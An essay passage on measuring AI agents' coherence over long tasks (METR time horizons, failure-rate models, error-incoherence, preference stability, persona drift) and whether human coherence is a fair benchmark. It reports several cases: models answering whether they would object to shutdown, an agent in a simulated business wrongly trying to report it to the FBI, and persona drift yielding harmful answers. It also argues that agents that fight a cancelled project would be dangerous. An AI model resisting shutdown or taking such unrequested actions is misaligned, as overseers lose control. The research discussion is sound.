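| Culture | Learning from other people | No; the beliefs depend on what a society teaches |

None of the work behind these proposals shows that, in any population, steadier beliefs about oneself are heritable or lead people to raise more children. Reputation is the most plausible reason selection may have favoured steady beliefs about oneself as well as consistent behaviour, since humans depend heavily on being trusted and can question one another about the past. But the best experiments on this explanation examine how people see themselves over only minutes or weeks.

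There is therefore a good case that selection favoured steady patterns of behaviour, which are widespread in animals and affect survival and reproduction. The evidence that it favoured a persistent self-schema is only suggestive, and the commenter conceded more than that evidence requires. This weakens one defence of the argument from strong selection. If people finish long projects partly because they see themselves as people who finish things, that belief may owe as much to upbringing and others' expectations as to natural selection.

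## Coherence in artificial agents and how it is measured

Researchers can restart an AI model from the same point as often as they like and compare its choices, which they can't do with a person. They have used this to measure how long a task agents can complete, how much repeated attempts differ, whether a model's preferences stay the same when questions are reworded, and whether its description of itself is accurate and stable. None of these is quite the same as coherence over time in humans.

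### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a 50% time horizon for each model it tests. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

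P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In February 2026, METR added an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of these, the estimated task length at which its success rate falls to one half depends on a few results and on the shape of the fitted curve. Estimates of shorter horizons seem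 more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually complete them several times faster. An agent may also fail a long task because it lacks knowledge it needs in the first ten minutes, even if it never loses sight of the goal. The horizon therefore measures skill, knowledge and coherence together. METR does exclude tasks that anyone could split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

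METR's horizon, like Ngo's t-AGI, uses human time as its scale, but METR times people who are new to the software they are working on. Someone who already knew it would often finish sooner.

### Newer results and real work

In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

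The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from inside AI companies are lower too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, from the Russian news site iXBT (2026), reports OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its staff gave to agents. The agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25 per cent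 of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

An agent with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of all four-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He attributes the gap to real work being messy, whereas benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. METR has found the same problem on a smaller scale, with agents doing much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. But the gap does not show how much longer an agent could work on a well-defined job, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

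### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and one failed step ruined the whole. The chance of success would then be

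P = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a horizon of 16 hours would complete a 32-hour task 25 per cent of the time. It would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, because solving 2^(−t/16) = 0.8 gives t = 16 × 0.322. For 99 per cent success, the length falls to 14 minutes. METR's early data fit this pattern well, which Ord took as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

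METR reported an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, well short of the 5.2 hours that Ord's constant-failure-rate model predicts. Kwa and colleagues had found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, while the model implies a factor of about three. So agents fail more short tasks than the model predicts, given how many long ones they complete.

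Later analyses used the more flexible Weibull curve, in which the exponent t/h is raised to a power κ. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, success falls more slowly on long tasks than it would at a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. The next table shows what these values imply for a person or model that completes half of all tasks of a certain length.

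| κ | One tenth of that length | Twice that length | Ten times that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.6 (models, lowest) | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.9 (models, highest) | 92% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |

Human success rates fall much more gradually with task length than those of AI agents. People complete some tasks that are far longer than those they finish half the time, but they also fail a surprising number of short ones.

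### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

People, and to a lesser extent agents, seem to become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord concluded this about agents in 2026, when he dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. If this were right, it would be important evidence about coherence, since an agent that becomes less coherent over time should become *more* likely to fail.

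But Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length cannot support the conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent. On these, its chance of success halves with every 16 hours of task length, and on the rest it halves with every hour. The agent will then complete 73 per cent of one-hour tasks, 58 per cent of two-hour tasks and 45 per cent of four-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, success would fall from 73 per cent to 53 and then 28. The failure rate therefore seems to decline, although it never changes within any task. Most of the long tasks the agent completes are ones that suited it from the start, much as Sozou's longest-lasting rewards were probably safe all along.

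METR's data suggest that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The human curve probably combines even more kinds of difference, since different people attempted the tasks. Some of them may also have given up on long tasks they could have finished.

Zhao solves this by comparing repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a task both succeed as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. If both succeed more often than that, the failure rate rises as the agent works. For five leading models in METR's older data, the failure rate did seem to rise, the opposite of what Ord had concluded. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also notes that the result may only mean that human time is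 a loose guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

A more direct test is to lengthen the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve fitted best, meaning each extra step multiplied the chance of success by about the same fraction. For example, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of success at each step would complete 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. In the remaining combinations, strong models were nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Ord's original idea may therefore be roughly right for simple, repetitive tasks, but the kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the model did.

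### Error-incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere asked whether AI models fail consistently or at random. They had in mind two different dangers. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal might do great harm on purpose, while one whose behaviour varies unpredictably is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident. They split a model's error into two parts:

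error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far its answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average. For example, if the correct answer is 10, a model that answers 12 four times has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that answers 8, 8, 12 and 12 has an error-incoherence of 1.

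| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 12 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

All three sets have the same average squared error, but that error is all bias in the top row and all variance in the bottom row.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions such as whether the model would object to being switched off. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

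Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, and with the number of actions it took when fixing bugs. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent. However, when the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The link between long reasoning and incoherence may therefore exist partly because confused models keep reasoning. Averaging several attempts also reduced variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent can't use averaging to undo an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

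As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models did better overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learnt the right objective before they learnt to pursue it reliably over many steps.

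### What error-incoherence leaves out

A model's error-incoherence can rise even when its bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 8 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. Soon after publication, critics on the forum LessWrong argued that the paper overstated its case, because random mistakes on exam questions are little evidence about whether a more capable system would pursue a goal. The paper's first version called the measure "incoherence", and the later name, "error-incoherence", is more accurate.

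Hägele and colleagues also say that the training goals for their tasks were not badly specified. If training goals are badly specified, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. The models they tested are from 2025 and are much less capable than those that can finish a week's work.

Error-incoherence compares separate attempts, so it does not show whether an agent keeps to its goal within a single attempt. A walker who could plan the same September twice might choose Wales once and Scotland the other time, and still complete both walks. An agent that always abandons its project on the third day has an error-incoherence of 0, because it fails the same way every time. People also vary between attempts, but they remember earlier ones, so researchers cannot make a clean comparison.

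### Ranking ants, people and companies

The paper takes its title from a theory that its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. He suspected that more intelligent beings are generally less coherent, and ran a small survey to test this. Four people together listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well a single fixed goal explains their behaviour, or how far they are *not* "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". None of the participants knew his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities on both qualities.

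The more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group considered it. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and the raters may have mistaken simplicity for coherence. They ranked an ant as very coherent, presumably because its behavior can be summed up in a sentence. But an ant moved to another garden may go on doing the same things to no purpose, as Fabre's wasp kept inspecting her burrow. A person who wants to feed her family will find another way if the shop is shut. Reaching the same result by different routes is better evidence of a goal than always doing the same thing, and by that standard humans would rank near the top.

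Sohl-Dickstein also suggested more objective measures, but these conflict. For a machine, he proposed testing whether it still performs well after small changes to the task. For an animal, he proposed working out how much of its time or food it uses for things that do not help it survive and reproduce. People adapt well to changed tasks, so they would probably do well on a version of the machine test. But someone who spends her evenings playing the violin would do badly on the animal test, however faithfully she practises.

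### Preferences across rewordings and over time

An agent whose preferences change when a question is repeated or reworded may undo its own work. Hägele and colleagues give an extreme example, a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every attempt. They chose it because its variance was among the highest in the set. They also cite work by Romanou and colleagues, in which rewording questions without changing their meaning lowered models' accuracy by up to 12 per cent.

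Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found more consistency in 2025. They asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tested whether the choices fitted a single ranking. Choices that form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, do not fit one. Larger models had fewer cycles, and their rankings stayed similar when the researchers rephrased the questions. GPT-4o's choices between earlier and later rewards also fitted a hyperbolic curve, as the choices of people and pigeons do. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in the same year that models' apparent cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions. Both results could be right, because a model could rank very different outcomes consistently and still choose almost at random between options it values about equally.

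People are sensitive to wording too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 per cent of participants chose to save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble. When the same option was worded as 400 people dying, 22 per cent chose it. Human preferences are fairly stable over time, though. Kris Kirby found that people's discount rates correlated at 0.71 with those measured a year earlier. Retesting after a year has no equivalent for a model whose parameters stay the same, because each new conversation starts from the same point. Preferences can still change when the company replaces the model with another, or within a single long task.

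In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether agents keep to their goals during a task. They gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job, then pressured them towards competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The others seemed to drift partly because they copied patterns from their own earlier actions.

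Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one person who tried it, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents would forget an order or misread a delivery date, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report its continuing daily fee to the FBI. The collapses did not clearly coincide with the agent running out of working memory. Newer models may do much better.

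These two experiments come closest to measuring the coherence over time that people show. In both, an agent has to pursue one goal while circumstances change, and the researchers can see when it stops pursuing it.

### What models know about themselves

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which it always took the riskier of two economic choices, though the examples never described the choices as risky. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model tended to describe itself as bold. A model trained to write insecure code likewise rated its own code as less secure. The models answered without any examples in their prompts, so the training had somehow given them accurate information about their own tendencies. This loosely resembles the case of K.C., who knew that he had become quiet but couldn't remember any occasion when he had been.

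In 2025, Pengrui Han and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires and found that the answers were quite stable but did not reliably predict what the models did in behavioural tests. A model's scores may therefore be stable only because training has made how it describes itself stable. The same doubt applies to human self-ratings, but spouses can confirm some of those.

For planning, it matters more whether an agent can accurately predict what it can do. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut found that every model they tested overestimated how likely it was to complete tasks, though most distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. The psychology students who expected to finish their theses in 34 days made a similar mistake, but they could see it once the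 34 days had passed.

A model's character can also change during a conversation. Companies train their models to behave as a helpful assistant, but the same model can play many other characters. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. They found a pattern of activity that was strong when a model behaved like the usual assistant and weak when it played a character such as a ghost or a mystic. In long simulated conversations, the pattern stayed strong when the topic was programming. It weakened when a user was emotionally distressed or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, and the models were then more likely to give harmful answers. Preventing the activity from falling below its normal range cut harmful answers by about half, without making the models noticeably less capable.

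People also behave differently with a professor than with a friend, but they usually return to their ordinary manner on their own and remember having been different. A model that has drifted returns to its usual assistant character when someone opens a new conversation, where it has no record of the drift unless someone supplies one. This makes its character hard to compare with the human figures for personality, which come from following the same people through years of continuous life. Someone who wants an agent to work for months has to either keep its character steady within a single stretch of work or begin each new conversation with accurate notes about what the agent was doing and how it tends to go wrong.

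## Whether human coherence is a good benchmark for artificial agents

People are the obvious standard for judging an AI agent meant to work for months, because they already complete expert projects on that scale. They can serve as a benchmark in three ways. Human working time can be the unit for measuring how long a task is. Human failures can be evidence of how hard coherence is to produce. Human behaviour can also be the target for how a good agent should behave. Human working time can be a useful unit even if people are not useful as evidence or as a target.

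### Human time as a unit

Measuring tasks by how long they take people lets researchers compare fixing a software bug with writing a legal opinion, in a unit everyone understands. But doubling the human time doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that it does. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

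The unit also doesn't account for what the person already knew. In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who gave the lidar example, pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in one second because he has studied it for many years. Byrnes suggested comparing AI with people who start a task knowing only what appears many times on the internet. Ngo replied that most human knowledge is on the internet, so one would have to cherry-pick questions to find such cases. Such cases may be rare in exams, but they are common in long projects, where an expert in the fourth week answers quickly by drawing on what they learned in the first three.

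Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. He also quotes METR's list of how its tasks differ from real work: a computer can mark every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces goals may change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Keeping to a goal is harder under those conditions, so tests that leave them out probably overstate an agent's coherence more than its programming ability.

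Hours of work also differ from calendar time. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, but a person spreads it over about twenty working days and has to resume the project after nights, weekends and other jobs. An agent that does the same amount of work in one unbroken run never has to show that it can resume a project.

METR has also tried money as a unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each one per cent gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent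 record, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work at that rate. The human estimate is very uncertain, but it includes time spent on failed ideas, which was most of the contributors' time.

The time humans take to complete a task is a reasonable measure for ranking similar tasks and tracking progress on them. Neither hours nor dollars measure coherence itself, because an agent can fail a long task for many reasons other than incoherence.

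### Whether the evolutionary argument works

The argument from strong selection treats people's failure to be coherent as evidence that coherence is hard to achieve. The argument works only if selection for coherence was strong, people are still poor at being coherent, and what was hard for natural selection is also hard for other optimisers.

There is little evidence of strong selection for planning months ahead. Many foragers needed little such planning, and nobody has shown that better planners raised more children. Weak selection could still have changed people a great deal over 50,000 years, but only if it kept acting in the same direction.

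Selection for some lasting commitments was probably much stronger. A child whose parents lost interest after a year was unlikely to survive, so lasting parental attachment must have mattered in every generation. Most people are good at staying attached to their children, but much worse at keeping New Year's resolutions and estimating how long a thesis will take. Strong selection and poor performance are therefore both plausible, but for different abilities, and the argument requires both for the same one.

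It is also unclear by what standard human coherence is poor, since nobody has found an animal that does better. People do much better with deadlines, notes and colleagues than on memory and resolve alone. And a forager who dropped a plan may often have made the right choice.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the strength of selection affects what we can infer from poor human coherence. Suppose coherence is equally likely to be hard or easy to evolve. The last column gives the chance that it is hard, given that people are poor at it.

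| Selection for coherence | Chance that people are poor at it, if it is hard | Chance that people are poor at it, if it is easy | Chance that it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Unknown, with a 30% chance that it was strong | 93.5% | 69% | 58% |

If selection for coherence was strong, humans' weak coherence is good evidence that it is hard to produce, but if selection was weak, it is almost no evidence. Someone who thinks strong selection unlikely should therefore become only slightly more confident that coherence is hard to produce. Even the 82 per cent is only the probability that coherence is hard for *natural selection* to produce.

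### Natural selection and AI training

Animals can evolve under strong selection for an ability and still fall far short of what machines do easily. Predators have selected antelopes for speed for millions of years, yet an ordinary car can outrun any antelope because engineers can use wheels and petrol. So the argument also depends on whether the same obstacles limit natural selection and AI training.

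Some of the obstacles are clearly different for AI systems. A human brain has to run on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Developers can give an AI system far more energy if its work is worth the cost. They can also reward exactly what they want, whereas natural selection favoured whatever led people to raise more children, and finishing a project only sometimes helped with that.

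People also get little practice at long projects. Someone who did nothing but month-long projects from the age of 20 to 60 would complete 480. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once and use all their attempts to train the next version. But Buckner (2021) points out in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that human practice is easy to undercount. He argues that ten minutes with a new toy may give an infant tens of thousands of training examples, because she sees the toy from many angles and her brain replays the experience in sleep. People may likewise rehearse a long project many times in their heads.

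AI systems can also learn from records of what other people planned and did, such as diaries, manuals and the revision histories of software. Children do too, but no one can read as many records as a language model trains on. But these records have gaps. The volunteers in METR's speed contest documented their 82 improvements, but probably wrote down much less about the failed ideas that took most of their time. A model trained on such records would have many examples of solutions but few of how people searched for them.

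One advantage of natural selection over reinforcement learning is that it needs no test of success, because individuals that do better leave more descendants, however late the benefit comes. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Newsroom America reports that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Many month-long projects fit this description, so training AI to do them may be hard even if human evolution had no particular difficulty with them.

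### Moravec's opposite conclusion

Moravec drew the opposite conclusion, that human weakness at a task is a sign that the ability is recent and therefore easy to copy. In *The Universal Robot*, he estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match the human retina and ten trillion to match the whole brain. He reckoned that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception. He gave the example of William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits but made a mistake that left every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

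Shanks kept to his goal for years and failed because he made an arithmetic mistake, not because he lacked coherence. Some other failures on long projects are probably similar, and a machine could avoid them by making fewer small mistakes, even if it were no more persistent than a person.

Moravec expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that learnt to see and move. He predicted that robots would simulate their surroundings in the 2020s and reason like people in the 2030s. Language models have acquired a good deal of common sense and reasoning from text, without first learning to move. This counts against the order he expected, but it supports his view that reasoning is easier to copy than it seems.

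If planning months ahead is also recent, that suggests people came to do it with little selection for that particular ability, by using the memory, language and imagination they already had. A machine with similar general abilities might then need little extra training to do the same.

One objection is that those general abilities took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the last step was easy only because they were already in place. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine could learn to plan for months from nothing. It is less persuasive when applied to current AI systems, which already have language and broad knowledge. They may still lack the human ability to keep learning from the work as they do it.

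### Reasons that do not depend on evolution

Ngo's other reasons in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* are unrelated to evolution. He thought language models struggled with long tasks because they get further from the situations they trained on as a task goes on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power, and developers gather less data because each attempt takes so long. He put less weight on the possibility that current designs were bad at long tasks, because he expected developers to fix them. A year earlier, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he had told the podcast host Filan that a system can manage in a narrow field by memorising rules of thumb, but needs something more to work over long periods.

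To illustrate the shortage of data, suppose a developer can run an agent for a million hours, and the agent works at human speed. That is enough time to attempt a million one-hour tasks but only 6,250 tasks of 160 hours. If the agent has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake in each hour, it will complete about one in 3,700 of the long tasks, so the developer would probably see only one or two successes to learn from.

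Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought developers could avoid this problem by training mostly on shorter tasks, then a little on longer ones. He expected this to reduce the computing needed for AGI to about 10^29 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^36 he attributed to people who thought long training was necessary. The same example shows why he could be right. If practice on one-hour tasks raises the agent's chance of completing each hour to 99 per cent, it will complete one in five of the month-long tasks without having practised any.

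This works only if a month of work is a series of similar hours. Byrnes thought it often is not. He imagined giving someone a machine unlike anything on the internet and letting them take it apart and rebuild it for weeks. They would understand it so well that they could suggest improvements after a second's thought. He doubted that a model could gain that understanding just from more text in its prompt, since no prompt would turn GPT-2 into the far more capable GPT-3. Ngo thought his scale already allowed for this, because new research that takes a person a month counts as a one-month task.

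On tasks that computers can mark, the length of task agents can complete has grown from minutes to about a working week in less than four years. This fits Kokotajlo's view better than the view that each increase requires vast amounts of training on long tasks. But the evidence is indirect, because companies publish little about the length of their training tasks. Byrnes's objection remains unresolved for research that requires new ideas, where METR's November results were much weaker.

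### The forecasts in the thread

Kokotajlo also asked Ngo when AI could act coherently for several days. Ngo called his answer "very haphazard". He assumed that AI in 2023 was at one second on his scale and would improve tenfold every 1.5 years. It would then take six years to reach 10,000 seconds, which he treated as a day, and six to seven years to reach several days. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so his guess implies a doubling about every 5.4 months.

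Kokotajlo expected progress to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought AI good at 2,000-second tasks would soon handle much longer ones, and would also automate much of AI research. He gave both his forecast and Ngo's, as he understood it, as task lengths in seconds.

| Year | Ngo | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | No limit |

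For models released since 2023, METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, exactly as Ngo had guessed, while its larger set of tasks gave 131 days. Commenting on this change, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. Growth does not yet appear to have slowed, since Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days) from METR's November results.

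The match with Ngo's guess is partly luck, because his scale covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's tasks are mainly about software. Kokotajlo's version of Ngo's forecast gives 100 seconds for 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that year was 12 hours, more than 400 times as long. The two measures would grow at the same rate only if progress spread from software to other work without a growing lag. That seems doubtful. Naam finds that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

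METR's figures suggest that growth has sped up, as Kokotajlo expected. According to Lee, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It therefore doubled every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the later doubling time could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.8 months, which is still shorter than the earlier one. The earlier increase should also have been the easier one, because most of it fell in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

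Ngo also predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". On METR's scale he was right, since the leading model that December had a time horizon of about six hours.

### Human behaviour as a target

Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. For example, researchers have compared children sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas. People easily overlook such differences because they assume human thinking does not depend on its surroundings.

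A comparison exaggerates human coherence if it assumes that people reach their goals by willpower alone, because real people rely on calendars, deadlines and colleagues. A fair test would compare people and agents with the same supports, and then without them. Buckner also warns against insisting on "real" or "genuine" versions of an ability, because critics can change what those words require whenever a machine meets the standard. Wiles needed notes to prove Fermat's last theorem, so an agent's use of a notebook is not a good reason to deny that it is genuinely coherent.

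The right target also depends on what the agent is for. A psychologist modeling the human mind needs an agent that forgets and drifts as people do, but a company that wants a bridge designed does not. Some human habits would be harmful in an agent. For example, people misremember their past opinions to match their present ones, whereas an agent's record of its decisions should stay unchanged.

### Whether long work requires coherent goals

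Some writers on AI risk argue that any process that does long, complicated work must have coherent goals, because it will keep undoing its own work unless it directs thousands of steps at one result. The longer and more varied the task, the more they expect the process to behave like an agent whose goal is the task. Some add that a mind full of conflicting impulses will become more coherent over time, as the impulses that plan ahead gain control over the rest.

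Sceptics accept that the whole process must be coherent but deny that the AI model inside it must be. A model with inconsistent habits learned in training could still do its part if a written plan and regular checks kept the work coherent. They also doubt that a model's impulses to plan ahead would come to dominate its other impulses, because training and surroundings probably shape a model more than its current goals do. The building of Cologne Cathedral partly supports their view, since many of the builders needed only to cut the next stone. But the masons could rely on architects who understood the design, and someone has to notice when a plan no longer makes sense.

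The argument from the nature of long tasks is convincing for a single project, where the agent or the system around it has to keep working towards the goal until it finishes, learns that it cannot, or is told to stop. But the argument doesn't justify giving an agent goals that outlast the project. People carry ambitions from one job to the next, and may fight to save a project their employer has cancelled. An agent that did the same would be very coherent, but quite possibly dangerous.

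### A lasting self or good records

Some people also argue that an agent needs a lasting self to act reliably where others may try to deceive it. It has to know which memories, instructions and resources are its own, much as an organism has to maintain a boundary with its surroundings. But secure records could provide much of this information. For example, an agent can check who wrote an instruction without a lasting view of its own character.

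Following a plan does not seem to require continuous memory either, since smartphone calendars help even people with severe memory impairments follow plans. Good records for an agent would include the goal, the reasons for it and who may change it. They would also list what the agent has tried, what failed and how often its estimates have been wrong. The record of wrong estimates is a self-model, but a table of past results would be enough to provide it.

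Records may not be enough if Byrnes is right about what people learn during a long project. An engineer who has worked on a new sensor for a month knows things she would struggle to write down. An agent that started each day with only its notes might know that a design had failed without understanding why. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of agents the same month-long project. One group would keep everything it learnt, including changes to the model's parameters, and the other would start each day with only its notes. If the second group did as well as the first, good records would be enough for that kind of work.
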